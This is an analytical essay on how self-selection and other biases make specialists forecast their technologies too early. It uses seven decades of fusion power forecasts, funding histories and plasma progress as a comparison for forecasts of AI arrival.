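# Selection Bias in Specialist Forecasts: Fusion, Nanotechnology, SETI and Space Settlement as Reference Points for AI

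## How self-selection can bias a field's forecasts

Self-selection is one proposed reason why specialists may expect their technology too soon. Someone who thinks fusion power is twenty years away has more reason to study plasma physics than someone who thinks it is a century away, so the field ends up with more optimists. When a ministry or a journalist asks these specialists for a date, their answer depends partly on what they have learned in the field and partly on what they believed before they entered it. Departures have the same effect, because people who lose faith in a technology tend to find other work and are then missing from the next survey of specialists.

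Four fields have forecasting records long enough to examine the idea. Fusion researchers want to make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. Molecular manufacturing would build products by using programmable nanoscale machines to guide molecules into place. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for signals from other civilisations, and advocates of space settlement want people to live permanently away from the Earth. Specialists in all four fields have made forecasts for decades, and none has reached its main goal. They are an obvious comparison for AI, where most public forecasts also come from people in the field. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reports that 80% of the recorded surveys went to AI researchers of some kind. A reader who knew the size of the bias could correct for it by moving each forecast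 later or lowering its probability, but it is much less clear that the size can be estimated from the older fields.

### A worked example

According to AI Impacts, a person's view of when AI will arrive depends partly on knowledge of the field, but also on general optimism and a sense of how technologies have developed in the past, which have little to do with expertise. Optimists are more likely to join the field, so specialists' forecasts should be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had studied the same material.

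To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose that many students could enter a hypothetical field, and each guesses how many years away its technology is. The guesses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 60 years and a standard deviation of 25. Only students who guess less than 40 years join.

The cut-off of 40 is 0.8 standard deviations below the average. About 21% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so about 21% of the students join, and their average guess is 25.8 years. The selection gap is the difference between the average forecast of those who enter and the average forecast of everyone who could have entered. Here it is 34 years, and it exists before any of the students have done research.

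The calculation uses the mean of a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with one side cut off. In words: divide the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off by the share of the curve below the cut-off, multiply by the standard deviation, and subtract the result from the original average. In symbols, for a guess X with average μ, standard deviation σ and cut-off c:

E[X | X < c] = μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (c − μ) / σ

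The symbol φ stands for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for the share of it below z. In the example z is −0.8, φ(z) is 0.290 and Φ(z) is 0.212, which gives 60 − 25 × 0.290 / 0.212 = 25.8. (A normal curve also produces a few guesses below zero, which make no sense as waiting times. Leaving them out raises the entrants' average only to about 27.)

The size of the gap depends a good deal on how choosy people are. With a cut-off of 30 years, 12% join and the gap is 42 years, but with a cut-off of 60 years, half join and the gap falls to 20 years. The gap also depends on how much people disagreed initially. If the same fifth of students joined but the standard deviation was 5 years instead of 25, the gap would be only about 7 years. Self-selection should therefore matter most when people's estimates of a technology's arrival differ by decades.

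Selection also makes specialists agree more than their knowledge justifies. In this example, the entrants' guesses have a standard deviation of about 12 years, less than half that of the whole group. The entrants agree because the people who disagreed didn't enter the field, so their agreement is not a sign that they know something.

The bias can also arise without a fixed cut-off. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, derived a similar result for rational people with different prior beliefs. People who pick the action they think most likely to succeed are more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. The same applies to choosing a research field. Suppose a student estimates how far each of five fields is from success. All five are equally far away, but each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 25 years. On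 average, the field that looks nearest will seem about 29 years nearer than it is, even if the student is not optimistic by temperament.

Real careers differ from both illustrations, mostly in ways that shrink the gap. People also join a field because a supervisor had a vacancy or because they enjoy the puzzles. If half the members joined for reasons unrelated to the date, and held the same views as everyone else, the gap would halve from 34 years to 17. The 34-year figure is not an estimate for any actual field.

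### How much learning removes

People in a field do not keep the guess they arrived with. They run experiments and watch other people's fail. The simplest way to model this is to treat a forecast as a weighted average:

forecast = (1 − w) × belief on arrival + w × date the evidence points to

The weight on evidence, w, is the share of a person's forecast that comes from evidence in the field. If everyone sees the same evidence and gives it the same weight, the evidence term is the same for entrants and non-entrants, so it cancels when we subtract one group's average forecast from the other's. The remaining gap is (1 − w) × 34 years, which is 34 years at w = 0, about 10 at w = 0.7, and about 3 at w = 0.9.

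Suppose the evidence points to 80 years and w is 0.7. The entrants will forecast 64 years on average, while the whole group would have forecast 74 if it had studied the same evidence. If the evidence instead points to 20 years, the entrants will forecast 22 and the whole group would have forecast 32. The gap is 10 years in both cases, but if the evidence is right, the entrants are less accurate than the whole group in the first case and more accurate in the second. A selection gap is a difference between groups, and it is an error only if the population's starting belief was at least as good as the entrants'. For a technology without precedent, that is an assumption, though usually a reasonable one.

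The weight on evidence is thus the important quantity, and it probably varies a lot between fields. Weather forecasters learn by the next morning whether they were right. In a field whose main event is decades away, a specialist may retire before any observation bears strongly on the date, so with little feedback to correct it, the bias from self-selection persists. AI Impacts similarly says that its own argument applies only to the extent that forecasts rest on personal judgment rather than on an explicit procedure that others can check.

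Even plentiful evidence may narrow the selection gap less than the formula implies, for two reasons. Specialists who conclude that their technology is a century away can leave, so the field's average no longer reflects what they learned. People also explain failures away. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people who had missed their own earlier predictions blamed outside, temporary and one-off causes, and so did not adjust their next prediction. Van den Steen derives much the same habit for rational people with differing priors, who credit success to their own choice of action and blame failure on circumstances. Van den Steen's later paper, *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, describes how such people overrate the precision of their estimates, and how this tends to get worse as they receive more data. A field could therefore learn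 enough to narrow its selection gap while becoming too sure of its answer.

### Other reasons why dates come out early

An early forecast date is weak evidence of self-selection, because at least six other things could lead a forecaster to give one. These explanations lead to different expectations about who gives early dates and when.

| Explanation | How it makes dates early | What to look for |
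|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | People who expect success soon join and stay | Newcomers already give earlier dates than classmates who chose other subjects |
| Real knowledge | Specialists have evidence that others lack | Specialists' dates prove more accurate, and outsiders move towards them after studying the evidence |
| Socialisation after entry | Members adopt the date their colleagues repeat | Newcomers start with ordinary dates and move earlier over the years |
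| Need for funds | A near date helps to win grants and investors | Dates are earlier in proposals and press releases than in anonymous answers |
| Planning fallacy | People picture their own plan going well | Specialists are too early about their own projects but not about other teams' |
| Publicity for near dates | Authors and editors pass over distant dates | Published statements are earlier than survey answers from the same kind of people |
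| Plans conditional on money | Readers drop the condition attached to the date | Dates hold where the money came and slip where it did not |

Real knowledge is the hardest explanation to separate from self-selection, because both lead specialists to forecast earlier dates than outsiders do, and only the outcome can show which was responsible. AI Impacts found that researchers working on general AI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, and acknowledged that greater expertise could explain the gap. Several explanations apply at once to the heads of AI companies. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described them as selected for optimism about AI and keen to raise money, but also as having the best view of the next generation of systems. It added that they had been too optimistic but were still among the most accurate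 about recent progress.

There is clearer evidence that the need for funds influences forecasts. For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s, a leading British company had predicted clinical trials in 1996. The interviewees found the earlier optimism hard to understand, and several mentioned the drug companies' money. A biotechnology researcher said of stem cells, then the new hope, that people were after funding and "the pressure is to hype". Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit from a rise in the share price long before anyone can check the promise, while patients and investors are harmed if it fails.

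Joan Haran, a research fellow at Cardiff University, called such overselling "discursive overbidding" in an article on the website of the Michael J. Fox Foundation, a Parkinson's research charity. Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, told Times Higher Education that scientists oversell their work partly because policymakers and the public want certainty about where research will lead. Someone who gives an early date for these reasons may privately expect a later one, whereas a self-selected optimist really does expect the early date. Anonymous surveys should therefore remove much of the bias from overselling but none of the bias from self-selection.

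The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. It can occur without self-selection or a grant committee. Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students nearing the end of their honours theses and asked when they would submit. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. About half missed even the dates they had predicted for a case in which everything went as badly as it could. These averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger.

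The students' estimates still correlated strongly with the real times (r = 0.77), so the students who expected to take longest generally did. A biased forecast can therefore still correctly rank which of two projects will finish first. Buehler and colleagues also found that the bias disappeared when they told people to connect their past experience with the prediction, and that observers who predicted other people's finishing times guessed too late. So if a fusion physicist predicts a rival laboratory's reactor too early by as much as their own, the planning fallacy is probably not the main cause. Findings about theses may not apply to whole technologies, though, and a specialist who forecasts a field may feel partly like a participant and partly like an observer.

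Published predictions can make a field's members seem to expect a technology earlier than they do. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the rest have no reason to, so anyone who collects predictions from the books will find only early ones. This bias is weaker in surveys, where people give predictions because they were asked. AI Impacts estimated that AI predictions in public statements and surveys differ by less than a decade.

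When a conditional forecast seems to have failed, the reader may have overlooked the condition. If a laboratory says "twenty years, if the budget triples" and the budget never triples, the forecast was never tested. A specialist can abuse this by adding the condition after the date has passed, but readers can check whether it was in the original document.

Socialisation, in which members of a field become optimistic through their colleagues, may call for the same discount as self-selection, in which they were optimistic before they joined. A reader who only wants to correct the field's average date therefore has little reason to distinguish the two. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to get better forecasts by asking newcomers, because that would reduce the bias from socialisation but not the bias from self-selection.

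People can join a field because a technology alarms them, as well as because it excites them. Someone who thinks a dangerous technology is ten years away has a strong reason to work on making it safe, while someone who thinks it is two hundred years away will probably find a more pressing problem. AI Impacts makes the related point that people who expect human-level AI within a decade will worry about it more, and so talk about it more, than people who expect it in a century. A field's worried critics and its enthusiasts may therefore share the same early dates, so their agreement should not be counted as independent confirmation.

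### The certainty trough

There is also a reasonable argument that the bias should run the other way, because the people closest to a technology know its faults best. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) concluded that uncertainty about a technology is high among the people who produce the knowledge, because they have seen experiments go wrong. It dips among those who use or rely on the results without having produced them, which is the trough of the title, and rises again among outsiders, who may distrust the whole enterprise. If laboratory specialists are the doubtful ones, the overconfident dates should come from programme managers, investors and keen users.

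Brown and Michael found a similar pattern in a small number of interviews. A lead researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, known for its work on cloning, expected stem cells to run into the same obstacles as animal organs. A kidney surgeon, who was further from the stem cell work, thought it would move quickly. Brown and Michael add that scientists seeking investment speak with great confidence about work they doubt in the lab. In that role they are users of their own results, and they can move in and out of the trough as needed.

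Myanna Lahsen raised a more basic objection after interviewing and observing climate modellers. It was often hard to tell a climate model's producers from its users, since several groups built different parts. The modellers were also sometimes less able than users to spot their models' shortcomings. It seems that people who work closely on a model can learn its flaws or become attached to it.

The certainty trough and self-selection can coexist, because the trough concerns how sure people are and self-selection concerns the date they give. A plasma physicist may say "thirty years, but it could easily be eighty" and still have a central estimate much earlier than other physicists'. The trough does suggest that "the specialists" is too coarse a group. A forecast from a working researcher should be read differently from one that the head of the programme gives to a parliamentary committee.

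### Two checks and their limits

There are two ways to check a field's forecasts before the technology arrives. One is to look for a receding date, a forecast arrival date that moves later as time passes, so that the remaining time shrinks slowly or not at all, as in the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away.

Repeatedly forecasting that a technology is thirty years away proves little, on its own, about whether the forecasts are bad. Suppose the technology has the same chance of arriving every year, about 2.3%, which gives it a one-half chance of arriving within 30 years. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, the yearly chance is still 2.3% and the median wait is still 30 years, just as an old radioactive atom is no nearer to decaying than a new one. A forecaster who said "thirty years" in 1960, 1990 and 2020 could have been right about the odds each time.

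That defence weakens as years pass without an arrival. If the median wait is 30 years, the chance of waiting 70 years without an arrival is ½ raised to the power 70/30, or about 0.2. If the median is 100 years, the chance is about 0.6. Someone who began with even odds between the two medians should now favour the longer one by about three to one, which is a real shift but well short of refuting the 30-year median.

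A sensible forecaster's expected date has to move later while the technology fails to appear, because each passing year rules out the earliest possible dates. A delay is more suspicious when the forecast rests on a list of steps. Suppose a specialist says that four machines must come first and that they will take thirty years. If three of them appear and the specialist still expects to wait thirty years, the list was wrong. A constant yearly chance of success would not explain the unchanged estimate in this case.

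Self-selection can also make a forecast date recede as new people replace those who leave the field. In the worked example, students join if they think the technology is less than 40 years from the day they join. If each new generation follows the same rule and learns little, the field's average forecast will stay near 26 years away for as long as it recruits. But the date would also keep receding if researchers repeatedly chose a convenient one when appealing for money, or if they based it on a plan that never received its budget. The check can therefore detect a problem with a field's forecasts without identifying the cause.

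The other check is to compare specialists with adjacent scientists, meaning scientists in other fields who can follow the evidence but did not choose to work on the subject. If self-selection is at work, the specialists should give earlier dates. But adjacent scientists are not a neutral sample, since some of them stayed away because they thought the technology was remote. In the worked example, the students who do not join guess 69 years on average, compared with 60 for all students. Comparing them with the entrants therefore gives a difference of 43 years, although the selection gap is 34. AI Impacts noticed the same effect and argued that most of the difference should still come from the specialists, because the group that stays out is much larger. This holds in the example, where the entrants account for 34 of the 43 years.

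Specialists have normally read more of the evidence than adjacent scientists, so a difference between the two groups' forecasts could also reflect knowledge. The cleanest test would be to ask students for a date before they choose a subject, then ask them again ten years later. Without such a test, the most useful comparison is with adjacent scientists who had to study the evidence closely for another reason, such as review panel members deciding whether a project deserves its funding.

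## Fusion power: seventy years of forecast dates

Fusion power would make electricity from the heat that light atomic nuclei release when they join. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they join only when they collide very fast, which requires heating the fuel to 100 million degrees or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons, and no solid container can hold it. Most research has used magnetic fields to keep the plasma off the walls, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. The main alternative is to crush a pellet of fuel with lasers.

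A power station also has to get much more energy out of the plasma than it spends heating it, and keep doing so for years. Paz-Soldan adds in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that the superconducting magnets must stay extremely cold only a few feet from the plasma. No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

### Dates given between 1955 and 1990

The best-known early forecast came from Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme. In August 1955, while presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy, he predicted that fusion would be generating electricity by 1975. According to Time's *The Atomic Future*, some scientists thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted that it was conservative. Modern Power Systems reports that when someone at the next Geneva conference asked how much longer it would take, he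 answered "Twenty minus two". His predicted date had hardly changed, and it turned out to be wrong. But Bhabha did not belong to the American, British or Soviet fusion programmes, which were still secret in 1955. He was closer to a scientist in an adjacent field than to a fusion specialist, so self-selection into fusion research is a poor explanation for the field's most famous failed forecast.

David Rose, a specialist in fusion reactor engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Science News in February 1968 that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. This implies a date between 1993 and 2003. Temming reprinted the forecast in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*.

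Official dates followed in the 1970s, mostly for a demonstration plant, meaning a first plant that supplies electricity to the grid but need not compete on price. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) traces what officials told Congress. In 1974 they moved the demonstration plant from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran the American programme, offered a choice of dates in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Each date was tied to a budget, with 1998 as the reference case. A 1980 act of Congress set a target of 2000. By 1984 ERDA's successor, the Department of Energy, was describing practical fusion power as 40 to 50 years off. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) adds that in about 1990 a government advisory committee proposed 2025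 for a demonstration plant.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Years away | Age of US programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Electricity from fusion by 1975 | 20 | 4 |
| 1968 | Rose | Fusion on the grid, 1993–2003 | 25–35 | 17 |
| 1976 | ERDA, reference case | Demonstration plant in 1998 | 22 | 25 |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant by 2000 | 20 | 29 |
| 1984 | Department of Energy | Practical fusion power, 2024–2034 | 40–50 | 33 |
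| 1990 | Advisory committee | Demonstration plant in 2025 | 35 | 39 |

The last column tests a remark by Peter Turchi, a physicist at a fusion company who had spent 60 years around the field. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalled that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20 years old, and so on. Under this rule, the forecast date moves two years later every year, compared with one year in the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away.

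A forecaster with no technical knowledge would also arrive at roughly Turchi's rule. Knowing only how long a search had lasted, and having no reason to think it was near its start or end, they would give even odds that it would last at least as long again. If the rule held exactly, the briefings Turchi sat through would have added nothing to that estimate. The dated forecasts fit the rule only loosely. The 1976 and 1990 dates come close, but Bhabha and Rose gave waits much longer than the programme's age, and the wait in the 1980 act was shorter.

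Turchi blames the receding dates on optimism and enthusiasm, which drive predictions when hard facts are scarce, and suggests that fusion experiments are too large and costly to repeat quickly. He also recalls that people once told the same 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion. Hundreds of spacecraft now use electric propulsion, so its receding date did not mean that the technology would never come. Engineers learned faster with electric thrusters because they could build and test them in quick succession.

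### Forty-five publications from 1985 to 2022

A handful of famous forecasts may not represent the field. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) gathered 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated the number of years until fusion power. They separated estimates for a first demonstration plant from those for a first commercial plant, took the midpoint where a source gave a range, and fitted lines to the results. They concluded that the expected wait was 19.3 years three decades before their paper, 28.3 years two decades before, 27.8 years one decade before, and 17.8 years at the time of writing.

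Those four numbers are points on a curve fitted to forecasts for demonstration plants, read off at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, rather than forecasts anyone gave. Only one of the underlying forecasts dates from before 2000 (a 1989 remark, "10 or 20 years away"), so the 1992 figure depends heavily on a single sentence. The numbers are easier to interpret as calendar dates, and they correspond to a first plant in about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. On this reading, the date receded by nearly two decades during the 1990s and by another decade during the 2000s, then stopped receding.

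Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines to estimate the average rate at which the forecast time remaining fell over the whole period. It would have fallen by one year per year if forecasters had kept to a fixed date, and not at all if the joke were exactly right. On average, it fell by 0.25 years per year for demonstration plants and 0.43 for commercial ones, so the forecast dates receded by about 0.75 and 0.57 years per year.

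Neither slope differs significantly from zero (p = 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial ones), so the straight lines cannot rule out the joke that fusion never gets any closer. Rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures, put the yearly change in the remaining time between a fall of 0.66 years and a rise of 0.15 for demonstration plants, and between a fall of 1.06 and a rise of 0.19 for commercial plants. The first interval excludes a fixed arrival date, which would mean a fall of one year per year, but the second excludes neither a fixed date nor no progress. The lines are also unsuitable for predicting an arrival date, because extending them forward gives a commercial plant in about 2100 and a demonstration plant, which should come first, about five years later.

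The curved lines fit better, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. They peak in 2006 at 29.2 years for demonstration plants and in 2001 at 53.0 years for commercial plants, then fall. Takeda and colleagues link the decline to experimental successes and, later, to the arrival of private companies. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the companies caused the new confidence or benefited from it.

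The data also have problems. Takeda and colleagues swap the two slopes at one point in their text, though their table of results and the next sentence have them the right way round. More seriously, they searched for phrases such as "years away" and "always years", which pick up the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. Eleven of the 26 numbers for commercial plants come from some version of that joke. One is from a book whose stated purpose was to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, and it went into the regression as a forecast of 50 years. Takeda and colleagues defend including such numbers on the ground that authors choose which saying to quote, so the number should reflect their mood. It may, but that does not make it a forecast. The jokes add noise but did not create the trend. Without those eleven entries, the remaining time for commercial plants falls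 slightly faster, by about 0.6 years per year, and the result is still not significant.

Some of the other entries are not their authors' own forecasts either. Takeda and colleagues counted Dean's history as a 2005 prediction that a demonstration plant was 20 years away. But Dean was reporting the 2025 target that the advisory committee had proposed in about 1990, and went on to say that the budgets it assumed never came.

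Takeda also co-founded a fusion engineering company, he told Gizmodo for its May 2026 article *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* He repeated there that scientists now believe fusion is 17.8 years away, although that figure was already four years old. The review is still the best attempt to measure the field's published expectations. It supports the claim that dates receded for decades, but provides much less evidence about the exact rate.

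### The 1976 plan and the missing money

Fusion specialists make the serious counterargument that their dates depended on money that never came. The best evidence is the 1976 plan, in which ERDA set out five funding paths, called Logics, and gave each its own date.

| Funding path | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | No total given |
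| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive (reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slower paths would not have saved money overall, because the laboratories would have had to pay staff for longer, but the faster paths needed far more money each year. The reference case, Logic III, required $410 million in 1978, $755 million in 1982 and over $1 billion in 1995, all in 1978 dollars.

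Converted to 1978 dollars, the appropriations Rowberg lists were $325 million in 1978, $322 million in 1982 and $168 million in 1995. From 1978 to 1998 they totalled about $4.5 billion, which was 29% of what Logic III required and about 41% of what the slower Logic II required. The budget was slightly above the Logic II level in 1978 and 1979, so the programme began on the path towards 2005, but funding then fell below that level.

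After the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which Congress approved in the mid-1970s, the cuts kept the United States from building any of the larger machines that the plan required. The cuts also ended a project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where staff held a dedication ceremony in February 1986 for a huge machine that had taken nearly a decade to develop. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* describes how the government shut the machine down the same day, before anyone had turned it on.

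The defence is stronger than an ordinary excuse because ERDA stated the forecast's funding condition in the original document, along with the likely result of ignoring it. ERDA wrote that at an arbitrary level of funding, a practical fusion power system "might never be built". The United States chose something close to that level and got the result ERDA had described. Dean, who chaired the planning committee in 1976, makes this case by plotting the plan's budgets against the real ones. Rowberg, who had no stake in the programme, conceded that a demonstration plant might possibly have been running on the plan's timetable if the money had come.

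Still, money may not explain everything. The reports of Bhabha's and Rose's forecasts mention no budget, so the defence does not obviously cover them. In 1974 officials postponed the demonstration plant by several years even though the budget was growing, from $40 million in fiscal year 1973 to $105 million in 1975.

Japan and Europe were also paying for fusion research, so it was better funded in the early 1980s than the American figures alone might suggest. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, collected the Japanese and European budgets for 1980 to 1986. Together with the American budgets, they come to about $4.7 billion in 1978 dollars, close to the $4.8 billion that Logic III, the aggressive American plan, required for the same seven years. The comparison is rough, because exchange rates moved a lot, and three programmes that each build a large tokamak learn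 less per dollar than one that builds a sequence of different machines. The combined effort might also have fallen behind the plan later, when the plan's costs rose.

### Should the forecasters have predicted the budget?

Even if every technical assumption in the 1976 plan was right, 1998 could still have been a poor forecast of when fusion would arrive, because the date also depended on whether governments would pay. Suppose a forecaster in 1976 had given a 20% chance to Logic III or faster, 25% to Logic II, and 55% to something slower. Even with perfect confidence in the physics, that forecaster should have given a demonstration plant by 2005 only a 45% chance.

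There were grounds for such doubts at the time. The planners themselves wrote that others would decide the need, the priority and the funding. They were asking for two decades of rising budgets, with no product to sell in the meantime. As recently as the late 1960s, a shortage of money had led a congressional committee to withdraw its approval for a plan to double the fusion budget over five years.

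A planner in 1976, in the middle of an energy crisis, could still reasonably have hoped for Logic III, though not have counted on it. The budget had grown about eightfold between fiscal years 1973 and 1977, or nearly sixfold after inflation, and Congress had several times given the programme more than the government requested. Oil was expensive, and nobody knew that its price would fall in the 1980s. In *Reflections on Fusion's History*, Conn (1999) concluded that outside events caused all the field's major upturns and downturns, and that scientific achievements were never enough to produce a sustained upturn, but this was easier to see in 1999 than in 1976.

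The target set in 1990 is harder to excuse. By then the budget had fallen for most of a decade, yet the committee that proposed the 2025 target assumed that it would roughly double, from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. Congress provided $244 million in 1996. Forecasters who have seen one funding assumption fail and then rely on a similar one are making a forecasting error, even if they state the assumption.

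Whether the date was a bad forecast therefore depends on what the reader wanted from it. As a measure of how well the specialists understood their machines, the 1976 plan was never properly tested, because the funding it depended on never came. But an electricity company that wanted to know when it could buy a fusion plant needed a forecast that included the politics, and for that purpose the date was badly wrong. Some of the fault lies with people who repeated "fusion by 2000" and left out the budget. The 1980 act did much the same in law. It set the target, but Congress never appropriated the money to meet it.

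### How far the physics advanced

Forecast dates measure opinion, but fusion also has a physical measure of progress. In 1955 J. D. Lawson, of Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, worked out what a plasma must achieve to be useful as a power source. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain the Lawson criterion as a relation between the energy gain and three properties of the fuel: its density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. Multiplying the three together gives a single figure called the triple product:

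triple product = n × T × τ

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre and T is their temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million degrees. The energy confinement time, τ, is roughly the number of seconds the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped.

A fusion plasma's triple product is its density multiplied by its temperature and its energy confinement time. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists a triple product of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ m⁻³ keV s for the Soviet T-3 tokamak in 1969 and 7.9 × 10²⁰ for TFTR in 1995, nearly 40,000 times as much. The density had only tripled, but the temperature was about 140 times higher and the plasma kept its heat about 90 times longer. No tokamak had beaten TFTR's record by August 2025.

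Early progress was so fast that it may have misled people. Between 1969 and 1978 the record rose 1,200-fold, doubling about every eleven months. Anyone who extended that trend from 1978 would have expected the record to reach about 7 × 10²¹ by about 1985. That is the level planned for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. In February 1979, according to San Diego Reader's *Star Chamber*, four American groups were racing to be the first to control a fusion reaction, and nearly everyone involved expected the race to be over by 1981. Believing that the steep rise would continue was enough to make people this optimistic, even if they had no special disposition to optimism.

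Progress then slowed. The record rose less than sevenfold between 1984 and 1995, even though the three largest tokamaks built up to that time were running. It stayed flat after 1995 partly because going much further required bigger machines, which governments did not fund. The experiments' aims also contributed. Wurzel and Hsu point out that the Joint European Torus (JET), a large tokamak in England, ran its 2021 and 2023 campaigns to demonstrate long pulses and prepare for ITER, not to break this record. JET did set records for the energy released in one shot.

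The triple product has limits even as a measure of physics. A plasma that is dense and well confined but too cold can score highly and still produce little energy. TFTR owed its record to unusually hot ions, but JET, with a lower triple product, achieved the highest energy gain of any tokamak, in 1997. Laser fusion has since passed ignition, the point at which a shot releases more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target, and the triple product is no longer useful for that approach beyond that point. The triple product also does not measure how well the rest of a power station would work.

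### A critic from inside the field

Lawrence Lidsky, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT who had worked on fusion for about 20 years, thought the real problem was the rest of the power station. Rose had been his mentor, and ERDA thanked both men for their suggestions on the 1976 plan. In 1983 Lidsky published "The Trouble with Fusion" in Technology Review. *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey, 1999) quotes the article at length to answer it.

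Lidsky accepted that researchers might well achieve their scientific goal. He objected that the deuterium-tritium reaction releases very energetic neutrons, which damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. The plasma needs a thick layer of material around it to absorb the neutrons, then shielding, then magnets, and Lidsky estimated that the reactor's core would therefore be at least five metres in radius. He argued that, for the same rate of heat transfer, the inner wall would face ten times the neutron flux that the fuel in a fission reactor does. He concluded that the reactor would be large, complicated, expensive and unreliable, and that a utility that could buy an ordinary nuclear plant would not choose it. "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it," he wrote. He wanted research to turn to fuels that release no neutrons.

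Stacey, a fusion engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, replied that better plasma control had since cut the likely radius to three or four metres. New steels and vanadium alloys might survive the neutrons much longer, and engineers had already made other complex machines, such as jet airliners, reliable. Stacey also noted that neutron-free fuels would produce 50 to 100 times less power per unit of plasma volume at the same pressure, and would need confinement 25 to 50 times better. This is a strong objection to Lidsky's remedy but a weaker answer to the complaint itself, because Stacey projected that fusion electricity in the mid-21st century would cost about 50% more than electricity from advanced fission plants.

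In fusion forecasts, people often confuse the date when physicists will reach their plasma targets with the date when a commercial plant will be ready. Physicists could reach every plasma target and still be unable to build a commercial plant. More money for tokamaks would not necessarily have helped if tokamaks were the wrong product. Wurzel and Hsu similarly describe the Lawson criterion as only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion concept succeeds commercially.

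Lidsky was also one of the doubters whom surveys of a field miss, because he left fusion research in the early 1980s. Robert Hirsch, who had started the 1976 planning, later argued in *Fusion Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that tokamaks compare poorly with existing fission reactors. Dean stayed and defended the programme. Stacey wrote that decision-makers and other influential people outside the field had come to agree more with the field's critics than with most of its researchers. Self-selection predicts this pattern, though a few prominent people cannot show how common it was. Stacey would say that the outsiders were less well informed.

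### Which explanations fit

A shortage of funding explains much of the delay in the United States after 1980, as a document written before the cuts proves. The shortage does not explain Bhabha's forecast, the slip of 1974, or why the committee of 1990 counted on a budget it was so unlikely to get.

There is also good evidence that early dates helped the programme. Rowberg describes how officials in 1971 offered 1980 as a possible date for proving fusion scientifically feasible, given adequate funding, and how the programme then received more than the government had requested. When officials reported in 1976 that a demonstration plant would have to wait until at least 2005, the responsible committee called the delay unacceptable and added funds to meet a date in the late 1990s. Congress's support weakened in the 1980s, as it became clear that a commercial plant was several decades off. Such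 conditions favour early dates even if no one lies, because a laboratory director who sincerely expects a plant by 1998 will do better than one who sincerely expects it by 2030.

Ordinary planning error probably also contributed. ERDA's pessimistic case for tokamaks put the demonstration plant only seven years later than the reference case did, with the same generous funding. If the physics turned out very badly, the plan was to reassess. The students in Buehler and colleagues' research also made worst-case predictions that were far too optimistic. ERDA's range can't be fairly judged against what happened, because the funding never came, but seven years is a narrow allowance for a machine that had to follow several others, none of which yet existed.

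The evidence for self-selection is weaker. Self-selection is consistent with the early dates and the departures of critics, but nobody asked young physicists for a forecast before they chose whether to work on fusion. A fixed preference for optimists would also make forecasts early by a fairly steady amount, whereas the curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted rises from 19 years to 29 and then falls to 18. The rise overlaps with the budget cuts and the fall with the arrival of private money. Self-selection could still explain part of the recent fall if founders of fusion companies are more optimistic than the government scientists who used to dominate the literature.

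People outside the field can be hopeful about fusion too. Takeda told Gizmodo about a poll of 4,000 members of the Japanese public, in which the most common answer to when fusion would first generate electricity was "within 10 years", chosen by about 27%. Fusion specialists may have selected themselves for optimism, but many of the people polled expect fusion power sooner than the specialists do.

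## Fusion projects with fixed deadlines

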